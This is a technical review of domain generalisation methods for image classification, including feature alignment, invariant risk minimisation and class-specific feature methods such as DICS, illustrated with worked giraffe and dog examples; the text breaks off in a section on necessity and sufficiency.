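# Domain-Invariant and Class-Specific Features in Out-of-Distribution Image Classification

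## Why a feature can be stable across domains and still useless for classification

Domain generalisation is a branch of machine learning concerned with classifiers that must work on a kind of data absent from their training. In image classification, a classifier might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then have to label sketches without having seen any. Ordinary classifiers often do badly at this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that do not carry over from one hospital to the next. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured the drop in accuracy on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures from camera sites it had trained on and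 41.04% of those from new sites in the same region with the same species.

A popular remedy is to make the network use only features that look alike in all the training sources. The intuition, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) trace through earlier work in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, is that a representation that hardly differs between training sources will also suit an unseen source. In *DICS*, Miao, Luo and Yang (2024) argue that this is not enough, using a giraffe as an example. On their account, a giraffe's coat texture and long neck appear in every style of picture, so a method that selects stable features will keep both. But dogs have a similar coat texture. Only the neck identifies the giraffe, and a network that relies on texture may label a giraffe in an unfamiliar style as a dog.

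The example is an illustration, not an observation of any network's behaviour. It is also somewhat simplified, since a quick line sketch of a giraffe may show no coat at all. Even so, a feature can be stable across sources without separating the classes, so a test for stability does not measure how well the feature separates them.

### The setting

A domain is a source of labeled images. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over images x and labels y. Two domains can therefore differ in how the images look, which label goes with which image, or how often each class appears. A difference in class frequencies, p(y), is called label shift. For example, giraffes would be much more common in a zoo's photo archive than in a pet shelter's, and dogs much less common.

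Each network has a feature extractor h, which turns an image x into a vector of numbers z = h(x), called its features, and a classifier head w, usually a single linear layer, which turns z into a predicted class w(z). The literature uses "feature" to mean either z or some part of it, as in the mathematics, or a visible property such as a long neck, as in the examples. No single coordinate of z is guaranteed to correspond to the neck, so arguments that move from one sense to the other deserve some suspicion.

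Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the images of all training domains and chooses h and w to minimise the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(w(h(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where ℓ penalises wrong predictions and the sum runs over all n training images. The domain of an image plays no part in the formula. ERM will accordingly use any feature that lowers the training loss, whether or not the feature keeps its meaning elsewhere.

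Domain generalisation has a close relative, domain adaptation, and results about one do not automatically hold for the other. In unsupervised domain adaptation the learner has labelled images from the training domains and also unlabelled images from the target domain, the one on which the classifier will eventually work. It can therefore compare the target's features with the training features and pull them together. In domain generalisation the learner has nothing from the target. As Li and colleagues point out, such images may be too scarce to collect: there may not be enough pictures in a given style of art to train on, however much effort one spends. The price is that any alignment takes place among the training domains alone, and its extension to the unseen domain is an assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call assumptions of this kind untestable, for ERM as much as for its rivals. (Usage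 is not uniform. Beery and colleagues file their camera problem under domain adaptation although they supply no training images from the new sites.)

### Four kinds of feature

Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | Separates the classes in training | Does not separate the classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable across domains** | The giraffe's long neck, in photographs and sketches alike | Coat texture common to giraffes and dogs |
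| **Changes between domains** | Green pasture behind cows, desert behind camels | Darkness and motion blur in night-time camera pictures |

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment about classifying cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Landscape colour is a spurious feature because its relation to the label holds in the training data but can change in a new domain. Beery and colleagues found similar behaviour in a commercial image-labelling service, which returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture. For cows at the seaside, its five most confident labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow".

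Features in the bottom right cell are little more than a nuisance. *WildIng* (2026), which studies wildlife recognition across regions, lists poor lighting at night, motion blur and vegetation in front of the animal among the difficulties of these images. Camera hardware belongs here too, since some traps use infrared and others a white flash. The blank background of a sketch also belongs here because it indicates the domain but not the class. But if one species mostly visits at night, darkness helps predict the label and belongs in the cell to the left.

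Much of the work on domain generalisation tries to remove the features in the bottom row. Miao and colleagues also want to remove the class-shared features in the top right cell. This is what they mean by asking for class-specific features, which mark one class and are rare in the others.

A feature's usefulness depends on the classes being separated, and its stability depends on the domains collected. Coat texture doesn't help distinguish a giraffe from a dog, but it helps a good deal with a giraffe and a guitar, so it is useless only for certain pairs of classes. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes the hope of telling real from spurious correlations by observing which ones change between training environments, which works only for correlations that do change. If every training domain shows cows on grass, grass counts as stable. *Disentangling Spurious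 Correlations* (2026), which studies text rather than images, makes the same condition explicit, and its experiments deliberately vary the strength of the spurious correlations between training environments. A pasture that never varied would appear both stable and useful for classification, like the giraffe's neck, and nobody could tell the two kinds of feature apart by inspecting the training data.

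### Three meanings of invariance

"Invariant" can refer to at least three conditions on the features Z and the labels Y, and authors do not always say which one they mean.

- Equal P(Z). The features as a whole have the same distribution in every domain, classes mixed together. Imposing this is marginal alignment.
- Equal P(Z|Y). The features of giraffes have the same distribution in every domain, and so do the features of dogs, and so on through the classes. Imposing this is class-conditional alignment.
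- Equal P(Y|Z). A given feature value carries the same probabilities for the labels in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which one classifier head is optimal in all training domains at once, which is closest to this third condition.

The terms are easy to confuse. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, call the first condition covariate alignment and the third concept alignment. They use "conditional" invariance to mean invariance of P(Y|Z), whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use "class-conditional" for a method that matches P(Z|Y).

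Nguyen and colleagues give an example in their appendix in which P(Z) stays the same across domains but P(Y|Z) and P(Z|Y) change. A feature has two values, 0 and 1, each occurring half the time in both the training domain and the new one. In the training domain, 90% of cases with value 0 belong to class 0, and 90% of cases with value 1 belong to class 1. In the new domain, the pairing is reversed, so a classifier with 10% error in the training domain has 90% error in the new one. Both P(Y|Z) and P(Z|Y) have flipped, even though the two classes are equally common in both domains.

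Equal P(Z|Y) does not guarantee the other two conditions either when there is label shift. Suppose that a detector for long necks fires on 90% of giraffe pictures and 10% of dog pictures in every domain. In a domain where half the pictures show giraffes, it fires on 50% of all pictures, and a picture on which it fires shows a giraffe with probability 0.9. In a domain where only a tenth show giraffes, it fires on 18% of pictures, and that probability falls to 0.5. P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains, but P(Z) and P(Y|Z) differ. If the class frequencies are also equal across domains, the other two conditions hold, because P(Z|Y) and P(Y) together determine the joint distribution of features and labels.

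For the third condition, Nguyen and colleagues give another example, which is directly relevant to the giraffe. When the feature has the value 0, the image belongs to class 0 with probability 0.9. When it has the value 1, the image belongs to class 1 with probability 0.51, barely better than chance. These probabilities are the same in both domains, so P(Y|Z) is stable. In the training domain, 90% of images have the informative value 0, and the error is 13.9%. In the new domain, 90% have the value 1, and the error rises to 45.1% because the two classes are almost equally likely for most images. No other rule based on this feature would do better in the new domain.

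The three definitions of invariance compare only domains, not classes, so a feature can satisfy all three without helping to tell classes apart. Suppose coat texture is visible in 90% of giraffe pictures and 90% of dog pictures in every domain, and the two animals are equally common in each domain. P(Z), P(Z|Y) and P(Y|Z) are then constant across domains, but the probability of "giraffe" given the texture is one half. An extractor that gave every image the same vector would also satisfy all three definitions.

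### The image collections

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets. The sizes given for the first five are from DomainBed, the public test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare methods under one procedure.

| Collection | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Photographs from four older datasets | 5 | 10,729 |
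| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras at four sites | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |
| Camelyon17 | Lymph node tissue from five hospitals | 2 (tumour or none) | 450,000 |

Li and colleagues found older photo-only collections such as VLCS too easy because modern network features already bridged much of the gap between one set of photographs and another, so they created PACS. Its seven classes are dog, giraffe, elephant, horse, guitar, house and person, so a PACS classifier could make the same confusion between dog and giraffe as in the opening example.

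Each wildlife camera in TerraIncognita has its own mix of species, and Galstyan and colleagues describe the label shift between sites as serious, whereas Camelyon17 has no label shift by design. Beery and colleagues, using a version of TerraIncognita with twenty sites, doubted that class frequencies explained the loss of accuracy at new sites, because the training sites taken together and the new sites taken together had similar proportions of each species. Their argument is weaker for the DomainBed version, which has four sites and tests on one at a time, so the test camera's species mix is not averaged with those of other cameras.

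Label shift also makes any single score harder to interpret. As Galstyan and colleagues note, a test domain with more images of easy classes will inflate accuracy, and this can hide a loss caused by the change of domain.

### What the evidence has to decide

Alignment need not fail just because giraffes and dogs share a coat texture. These methods also train with an ordinary classification loss, which pushes the network towards the neck because a shared texture cannot separate the two animals. Texture could still do harm in two ways. It may receive weight in the classifier head because it helps distinguish the animals from guitars and houses, and then determine the prediction in a new domain where the neck is cropped or badly drawn. Or it may partly separate the two animals in the training images but not in the new domain, in which case it was a spurious feature all along and belongs in the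 bottom row of the table. Miao and colleagues are not entirely clear about which they mean. They present texture as domain-invariant, but later in the same discussion they describe reliance on features that "lack true invariance".

Alignment may also fail for reasons other than features shared between classes. Nguyen and colleagues list what the approach needs to work: invariant features must exist, they must correlate strongly with the labels, and there must usually be enough training domains to reveal them. The giraffe's coat concerns only the second requirement. Alignment might instead fail because class frequencies differ between domains, or because features that match across the training domains differ in the unseen one. These explanations call for different remedies. If shared features are the cause, errors in a new domain should occur mostly between classes that share features, and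 a method that requires class-specific features should reduce those errors more than alignment alone does. If the cause is something else, such a method may still raise accuracy, but not for the reason its designers give.

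## What feature alignment and invariant risk minimisation optimise

Methods that look for invariant features keep the classification loss of ERM and add a second term:

total loss = classification loss + λ · penalty

The penalty is zero when the features meet an invariance condition on the training domains, and it grows as they depart from that condition. The experimenter chooses the penalty weight λ. The methods differ mostly in the penalty, and the common penalties correspond roughly to the three conditions above: equal P(Z), equal P(Z|Y) and equal P(Y|Z).

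The alignment penalties come from domain adaptation, where they compare source images with target images. In domain generalisation, the same formulas compare the training domains with one another. If sketches are the unseen domain in PACS, the penalties compare photographs with paintings, photographs with cartoons, and paintings with cartoons.

### Matching the distribution of features

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions, estimated from samples. Let z and z′ be the features of two random images from one domain, and u and u′ those of two random images from another. Then

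MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2·E[k(z, u)],

where E is an average and k, the kernel, is a measure of similarity between two vectors. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The penalty is positive when images resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble images from the other one. An equivalent description, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use for this family, is the distance between the two domains' average features after the kernel has embedded them in a larger space. With the plain dot product as kernel, that space is the feature space itself and MMD compares only the two mean vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

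A training step draws a batch of images from each training domain and computes their features. It then averages the kernel over pairs within each domain and pairs across domains, adds λ times the resulting penalty to the classification loss, and updates the network by gradient descent. The classification loss changes both the feature extractor h and the head w, but the penalty doesn't depend on w, so it changes only h. The penalty doesn't depend on the labels either, so its gradient can pull the features of a photograph of a giraffe towards those of a cartoon of a dog.

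CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares less. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compute the covariance matrix of the features in each domain, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Their penalty is

(1/4d²) · ‖C₁ − C₂‖²,

where d is the number of coordinates, C₁ and C₂ are the two covariance matrices, and the norm sums the squared differences between their entries. The training step is the same as for MMD, with covariances in place of kernel averages. In this original form a coordinate whose average shifts between domains costs nothing as long as its spread stays the same. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use in DomainBed closes that gap by matching means as well as covariances. Two distributions can still agree in both and differ in shape, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016)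 acknowledges while reporting that the method works fairly well in practice.

Sun and Saenko trained a network on product pictures from Amazon, with unlabelled webcam pictures as the target, and tracked the covariance distance between the two domains. Without the penalty, the distance grew to at least a hundred times the value it reached with the penalty. Ordinary training evidently pushed the domains apart, and the penalty appears to have limited this, but a smaller distance does not by itself mean a better classifier.

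### Matching features by means of a domain classifier

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) replaces the explicit distance with a second classifier. Ganin and colleagues add a domain classifier c, which predicts from the features which domain an image came from. If the best such classifier does no better than chance, no rule that c can represent distinguishes the domains. For two domains, the corresponding distance is about 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the domain classifier's error rate. This distance is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it is wrong half the time.

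Training looks for a saddle point of

E = L_class(h, w) − λ · L_dom(h, c),

where L_class is the loss on class labels and L_dom the loss on domain labels. The extractor h and the head w minimise E, while c maximises it. With learning rate μ, each step makes three updates:

- w ← w − μ · ∂L_class/∂w
- c ← c − μλ · ∂L_dom/∂c
- h ← h − μ · (∂L_class/∂h − λ · ∂L_dom/∂h)

Training makes the head better at predicting the class and the domain classifier better at predicting the domain. The minus sign inside the last bracket makes the extractor change in a way that helps the head and hinders the domain classifier. Ganin and colleagues point out that with a plus sign there, training would make the features *more* different across domains.

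Ordinary backpropagation adds the gradients from different losses, so it does not produce that minus sign by itself. A gradient reversal layer between h and c supplies it. The layer returns its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. An earlier version, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplies by −λ instead. Because λ is inside the layer, it scales only the gradient that reaches the extractor, so a small λ does not slow the domain classifier's learning.

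Ganin and colleagues illustrate the effect with two crescent-shaped classes of points in the plane. The target domain is a copy of the source rotated by 35 degrees. Training used the target points without their labels, as is usual in domain adaptation. DANN classified every point in both domains correctly, whereas the same network without the reversed gradient misclassified some target points.

A domain classifier c that performs at chance level may simply be a poor classifier. The theory behind DANN applies only if c can represent every rule that the label head can. Otherwise, the label head might use a difference between domains that c cannot detect.

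The class-conditional version, CDANN, makes the comparison within each class. The domain classifier has to tell photographed giraffes from painted giraffes, and photographed dogs from painted dogs, and the reversed gradient makes each of these tasks harder. One way to write the objective is

E = L_class(h, w) − λ · Σ_y L_dom(h, c_y),

with a separate domain classifier c_y for each class y and a domain loss computed on images of that class alone. The step needs labels in each domain under comparison, which the training domains have. A practical difficulty remains where there are hundreds of classes, as in DomainNet, because a batch may contain only an image or two of each.

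### Matching the best classifier

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) leaves the distribution of features free to vary. Write R_e for the average classification loss in training domain e. Arjovsky and colleagues pose this problem:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘h) over h and w,

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘h) over all heads w̄, for every e.

Invariant risk minimisation is a two-level problem. The outer level minimises total loss over the features and the head. The inner level requires that, with the features fixed, a separate head for any one domain would not lower that domain's loss, so a head trained only on cartoons would have to match one trained only on photographs. In the cow and camel example, green pasture fails this test if 80% of cows stand on grass in one domain and 90% in the other, because the best weight for "green" then differs between the domains.

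Solving the inner problem in full at each training step would take a lot of computation, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty based on the gradient of each domain's loss R_e with respect to w. This gradient is zero if w is already the best head for domain e, because no small change to w then lowers R_e. They do not penalise the distance between w and each domain's best head because that distance can grow as h removes a spurious coordinate. When h shrinks the coordinate towards zero, each domain's best head enlarges its weight on it to compensate, and the distance grows without limit just before the coordinate disappears.

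This leaves a loophole: an extractor can multiply all its features by a tiny number while the head divides by it. The predictions stay the same but the penalty shrinks. The solution is to fix the head at the number 1 and let the rest of the network produce the class scores f(x) directly. The practical version, IRMv1, is

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (∂R_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

For two classes with labels y of 0 and 1 and cross-entropy loss, the derivative is the average over domain e of (p − y) · f, where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and f is the score. Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note the general pattern in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, where the gradient for a weight in the head is the prediction error times the feature. The derivative is positive if the scores are overconfident for that domain, negative if they are underconfident, and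 zero if scaling them all by the same factor would not reduce the loss. IRMv1 therefore checks for only one kind of error in the head. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel in the average, so a zero penalty does not establish that the full IRM condition holds, though how much this matters is a question for the proofs.

During training, Arjovsky and colleagues' code randomly splits each domain's examples into two halves, computes the derivative on each, and multiplies the two derivatives to estimate the penalty. Squaring a single derivative would overstate the penalty on average, because squared sampling noise does not cancel out.

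*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduces risk extrapolation and a simpler variant, V-REx. V-REx minimises Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m), the sum of the losses in the m training domains plus β times their variance. If a network relies on a spurious feature that is more reliable in one domain than in another, its losses in those domains will differ, and the variance term penalises the difference. The paper presents this approach as a way to learn invariant predictors without requiring invariant features. It also notes that when one domain is inherently noisier, the penalty can make predictions equally bad in all domains.

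### The constant solution

A network that gives every image the same features also incurs none of the training penalties. If h returns a vector of zeros for every image and the head has no bias term, all class scores are zero.

- MMD is zero because every kernel value is the same: k + k − 2k = 0.
- CORAL is zero because the means coincide and both covariance matrices contain only zeros.
- The domain classifier of DANN can do no better than guess from the size of each domain, and in CDANN the same is true within each class. The domain loss is then as high as the extractor can make it.
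- The IRMv1 penalty is zero because multiplying a score of zero by any w leaves it at zero.
- V-REx has no variance to penalise, since the network assigns equal probability to all K classes and its loss is log K in every domain.

This is no secret in the literature. Sun and Saenko warn that a network could map all images to a single point, and Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, observe that a constant map gives zero distance under any measure of discrepancy between distributions. For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the zero vector and rely on the classification loss to exclude it. (The full IRM condition is stricter than its penalty here. If heads may learn a constant offset, each domain's best head will predict that domain's class frequencies, and the heads will disagree wherever the frequencies do.)

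The classification loss ordinarily rules out mapping every image to the zero vector, because that gives a loss of log 7, or about 1.95, on the seven classes of PACS, and almost any useful feature lowers it. But a network can also be constant over part of the data. If h gives one vector to every giraffe and every dog and another to every guitar, and class frequencies are the same in every domain, every alignment penalty is still zero and the IRM condition still holds. Only the classification loss is higher because h does not distinguish giraffes from dogs.

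### Texture and neck: a constructed example

The following numbers are invented to show how the criteria differ. Two detectors, texture T and neck N, each return 1 or 0. T returns 1 for 90% of giraffes and 80% of dogs, while N returns 1 for 95% of giraffes and 2% of dogs. These rates are the same in every domain, so both features are perfectly stable within each class. The domains differ only in their share of giraffes, which make up 50% of the images in domain A and 80% in domain B. The remaining images are of dogs.

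| | Texture, A | Texture, B | Neck, A | Neck, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all images with the feature | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.485 | 0.764 |
| Share of giraffes with the feature | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of dogs with the feature | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of giraffe if the feature is present | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Probability of giraffe if the feature is absent | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

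Marginal alignment compares the values in the first row of the table. Between the domains, the texture value changes by 0.03 and the neck value by 0.279, so the penalty falls mostly on the neck detector, which is the better feature. A domain classifier that received only the neck detector's output could identify the domain of 64% of images drawn equally from A and B, compared with 51.5% for texture. CORAL without its mean term also penalises the neck detector more, because the variance of its output changes from 0.250 to 0.180, while that of texture changes only from 0.128 to 0.106.

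This is more than an accident of the chosen numbers. When the rates within each class are fixed, the change in a detector's overall rate equals the change in class frequency times the gap between the classes. For texture that is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, and for the neck it is 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.279. Under label shift of this kind, a detector that separates the classes better always incurs a larger difference in means. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a starker case, in which half the source images and 90% of the target images belong to class 1. If alignment forces the predicted classes to have the same frequencies in both domains, a classifier that is right about the source will assign class 1 to half the target images, so at least 40% of its target predictions are wrong. (They put its accuracy at no more than 20%, but their own numbers allow up to 60%.)

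Class-conditional alignment compares the second and third rows, where nothing changes, so its penalty is zero for both features and does not favour either one.

The last two rows are the relevant ones for IRM. When texture is present, the probability that the image shows a giraffe rises from 0.53 in A to 0.82 in B. When the neck is present, it rises only from 0.98 to 0.995. The IRM criterion therefore favours the neck, although strictly neither feature meets it. Fitting one set of scores for each feature to A and B together gives an IRMv1 penalty of 0.016 for texture and 0.0013 for the neck. The losses that V-REx compares also differ less for the neck, at 0.16 in A and 0.14 in B, than for texture, at 0.73 and 0.55.

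In this example, IRM favours the class-specific feature because label shift changes the class probabilities less when the feature is more accurate. Going from A to B multiplies the odds of "giraffe" by four whichever detector fires, but the probability changes little when the odds are already very high or very low. A detector that never erred would give probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 in both domains, so it would pass the test completely.

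Suppose now that giraffes make up half the images in both domains. The columns for B become the same as those for A, and marginal alignment, class-conditional alignment and IRM penalise neither feature. The classification loss therefore determines the choice, and it is much lower for the neck. The best rule based on texture alone is right 55% of the time and has a cross-entropy loss of 0.683, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. The best rule based on the neck is right 96.5% of the time and has a loss of 0.149.

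In this last case, class-conditional alignment and IRM agree because the rates within each class are stable. Suppose instead that the dogs in one domain are mostly poodles and those in the other are mostly greyhounds, with equal numbers of dogs and giraffes in each domain. A feature that identifies the breed predicts "dog" equally well in both domains, so it satisfies IRM. But the feature's distribution among dogs differs between the domains, and CDANN penalises that difference. So matching P(Y|Z) does not imply matching P(Z|Y), even when class frequencies are equal.

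### What the penalty weight does

At λ = 0, every method here is ordinary training. As λ rises, the network loses classification accuracy on the training domains in exchange for a smaller penalty, and the constant solution's loss falls relative to that of other solutions. Galstyan and colleagues note that the extractor may learn nothing useful if the penalty has too much weight, and that the domains remain distinguishable if it has too little.

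The label-shift version of the example shows the transition. Let the network use one feature only, coded as 0 or 1, and let the penalty be the squared difference in means between A and B, which is MMD with a dot-product kernel. The classification loss is the average over the two domains. The total loss is then:

| Feature in use | Classification loss | Penalty | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 8 | Total, λ = 20 |
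|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 0.149 | 0.0778 | 0.227 | 0.772 | 1.706 |
| Texture | 0.638 | 0.0009 | 0.639 | 0.645 | 0.656 |
| None (constant) | 0.647 | 0 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

The neck gives the lowest total for λ up to about 6.4. Texture, which barely separates the classes, gives the lowest total between 6.4 and 10.4, and the constant does above 10.4. A moderate penalty is harmless here, but a strong one selects the class-shared feature even though the objective still includes the classification loss.

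These thresholds don't apply exactly to a real network, which can use both features and also rescale them. If it coded the neck as 0 or 0.1 and multiplied the head's weight by ten, its predictions would stay the same and the penalty would fall by a factor of a hundred. Arjovsky and colleagues held the head fixed in IRMv1 to prevent this. Rescaling is less effective against DANN because a domain classifier can undo it by enlarging its own weights.

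λ also has no agreed scale. Sun and Saenko set it so that the classification and CORAL losses are roughly equal at the end of training, a choice they call reasonable but do not derive. Ganin and colleagues use λ = 6 for their crescent dataset. The code for IRM's toy regression multiplies the prediction error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000. These values cannot be meaningfully compared across methods because each penalty has its own units.

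Choosing the penalty weight β by training loss can also give the wrong value. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tests V-REx on coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is misleading in the test domain. Of the values shown, β = 100 gave the lowest loss in the worse of the two training domains. Higher values raised the training losses but made performance more even across domains, because the network relied less on colour and more on shape. Choosing β by the worst training loss would therefore have given too low a value.

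With equal class frequencies in A and B, texture and neck both incur zero penalty at any λ, so raising λ cannot remove texture from the features. Keeping texture would do little harm in the two-animal problem. If the two detectors are independent within each class, a long neck multiplies the odds of "giraffe" by 47.5 and visible texture by only 1.125, so a well-fitted head would give texture very little weight. If the classes included guitars and houses, the head would give texture more weight, and the alignment penalties would not reduce that weight as long as texture's rates within each class stayed the same across domains.

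## How methods that demand class-specific features work

The penalties above compare domains, and only the classification loss separates the classes. A smaller group of methods also requires the features of each class to differ from those of the others. Some of these methods push the classes apart in feature space during training. Others score features by whether they are necessary and sufficient for the label, and either train the model to learn high-scoring features or select them.

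### Pushing the classes apart

DICS, the method that Miao and colleagues propose for the giraffe problem, minimises

L = L_C + α · L_DI + β · L_CS.

L_C is the ordinary classification loss, L_DI is a term for domain invariance, L_CS is a term for class specificity, and α and β are weights. DICS computes L_DI and L_CS on features from which it has subtracted an estimate of the domain's style.

That estimate is a single learned vector v_e for each training domain e. Every training step draws images from all the training domains and first adjusts v_e to make it more similar to the features of that domain's images. The measure of similarity is

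sim(a, b) = cos(a, b) / (τ · √d),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, d is the number of coordinates and τ, the temperature, is 0.07. DICS then freezes v_e and computes rᵢ = zᵢ − v_e for each image i.

Subtracting one vector shifts all of a domain's features by the same amount. This can remove a constant effect of the blank background in sketches, but not a change of style that affects giraffes and dogs differently. The similarity loss also determines only the direction of v_e, not how much to subtract, because the cosine ignores length. Under label shift, subtraction can even create differences between domains within a class. Suppose v_e equals the domain's average feature. The invented neck detector from the earlier example fires on 95% of giraffes in both domains, but its average over all images is 0.485 in domain A and 0.764 in domain B, where giraffes are more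 common. Subtracting these averages changes its average value for giraffes from 0.95 in both domains to 0.465 in A and 0.186 in B.

An unseen domain has no learned vector to subtract, but prediction does not need one in the printed equations, because the classification loss applies the head to the full features z. The subtraction affects predictions only indirectly, through the encoder (the feature extractor) that all three losses train.

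L_DI is the average of −log sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) over pairs of images of the same class. It is meant to pull together a photographed giraffe and a painted one, although the printed sum also includes pairs from the same domain. L_DI is stricter than the class-conditional alignment in CDANN, whose penalty vanishes once photographed giraffes as a group have the same distribution of features as painted giraffes. L_DI keeps falling until all giraffe features point in the same direction, so it also penalises variation in pose or breed, but not a texture that all giraffes share with all dogs.

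L_CS deals with that texture. DICS keeps a memory queue of labeled features from recent batches, because a single batch contains too few images for a good comparison and comparing against the whole training set would take too long. For each new image, it measures the similarity of rᵢ to every stored feature and sums the stored labels, weighted by these similarities. The result is a soft label, such as "81% giraffe, 19% dog", and L_CS is the cross-entropy between it and the true label.

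Suppose the queue holds equal numbers of giraffes and dogs, and a new giraffe has a cosine of 0.8 with the stored giraffes and 0.7 with the stored dogs. If the weights are proportional to exp(cos/0.07) and sum to one, the soft label is 81% giraffe and the loss is 0.21. Reducing the cosine with the dogs to 0.5 raises the giraffe share to 98.6% and lowers the loss to 0.014. Training can reduce this cosine by making the features depend less on what the two animals have in common.

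The example assumes that the weights sum to one, which the printed formula does not require. In that formula, the soft label is a plain weighted sum, and the cross-entropy uses only its entry for the true class. The stored dogs do not contribute to a giraffe's entry, so the formula rewards similarity within a class but does not penalise similarity between classes. Miao and colleagues describe the loss as penalising similar features in different classes, which implies some normalisation that the equation omits. The result also depends on the factor √d. With 2,048 coordinates, as is usual for the ResNet-50 network they use, the cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 would give the giraffe a share of only 51%.

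The stored features come from slightly older versions of the encoder, and they would stop being comparable with new ones if the encoder changed quickly. After each training step, DICS therefore sets

θ ← 0.999 · θ + 0.001 · θ′,

where θ are the encoder's previous weights and θ′ the weights after the gradient update. The encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards its updated version. Miao and colleagues take the value 0.999 from MoCo, an earlier method that also learns by comparing images with a queue of stored features. Their preferred queue is four batches long, so the encoder barely changes while a feature is in it. The queue may be too short for collections with many classes. With 32 images from each of five training domains of DomainNet, it would hold 640 features for 345 classes.

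### Other ways to combine alignment and separation

Combining alignment with separation is older than DICS. DDIAN, which Rahman, Fookes and Sridharan (2021), in *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization*, introduced, uses one domain classifier for all images, as in DANN, and one for each class, as in CDANN. It adds the loss

½ · Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − c_y‖² / (Σ_{j≠y} ‖zᵢ − c_j‖² + φ),

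where c_j is the centre of class j, y is the image's own class and φ is a constant. The loss is small when an image lies close to its own centre and far from the others. But the denominator adds up the distances to all the other classes, so one similar class hardly affects it. Suppose a giraffe lies at squared distance 1 from the giraffe centre and 20 from each of the six other centres in PACS. Moving the dog centre in to a squared distance of 1 raises the giraffe's loss only from 0.0042 to 0.0050. In a normalised version of DICS, a nearby dog gets much more weight than a distant guitar.

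*Robust Domain-Free Domain Generalization with Class-Aware Alignment* (Zhang, Ragab and Sagarna, 2021) introduces DFDG, a method for data without domain labels. DFDG aims to preserve similarity between classes. Its loss includes a term that pulls each image's predicted class probabilities towards the average for its class, so the network isn't penalized for giving every giraffe a 10% probability of being a dog. A separate step shuffles the pixels that have the least influence on the prediction, so that the network relies less on backgrounds.

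Long, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rethinking Domain Generalization* that features trained with DANN often separate the classes worse than features from ordinary training. Their method, DMDA, first removes the feature channels that matter least for a class. It then aligns domains within groups of similar images because, they argue, aligning running dogs with pictures of dogs' heads could discard the features of the body and legs. The true class determines which channels to remove during training, but the predicted class determines this at test time, so an early mistake may remove the channels that would have corrected it.

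Contrastive learning pulls chosen pairs of images together in feature space and pushes other images away. The pairs are usually two altered copies of the same picture. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* that adding a contrastive loss with such pairs makes domain generalisation worse. Pairing two copies of a photograph does not train the network to place photographs near sketches. Their method, DCCL, also pairs images of the same class from different domains, alters the copies more strongly and ties the features to those of the pre-trained network. This last step matters because pairs drawn from the training domains cannot connect those domains to an unseen one.

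### Necessity and sufficiency

The losses above define class specificity by distance between features. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, define it by what would happen to the label if a feature were present or absent. They use cats as examples:

- Cat feet are sufficient but not necessary. A picture with cat feet shows a cat, but a picture of a cat may not show its feet.
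- Pointed ears are necessary but not sufficient. An animal without them is not a cat on this account (folded-ear breeds aside), but foxes have them too.
- A short mouth is both, if the only task is to tell cats from foxes.

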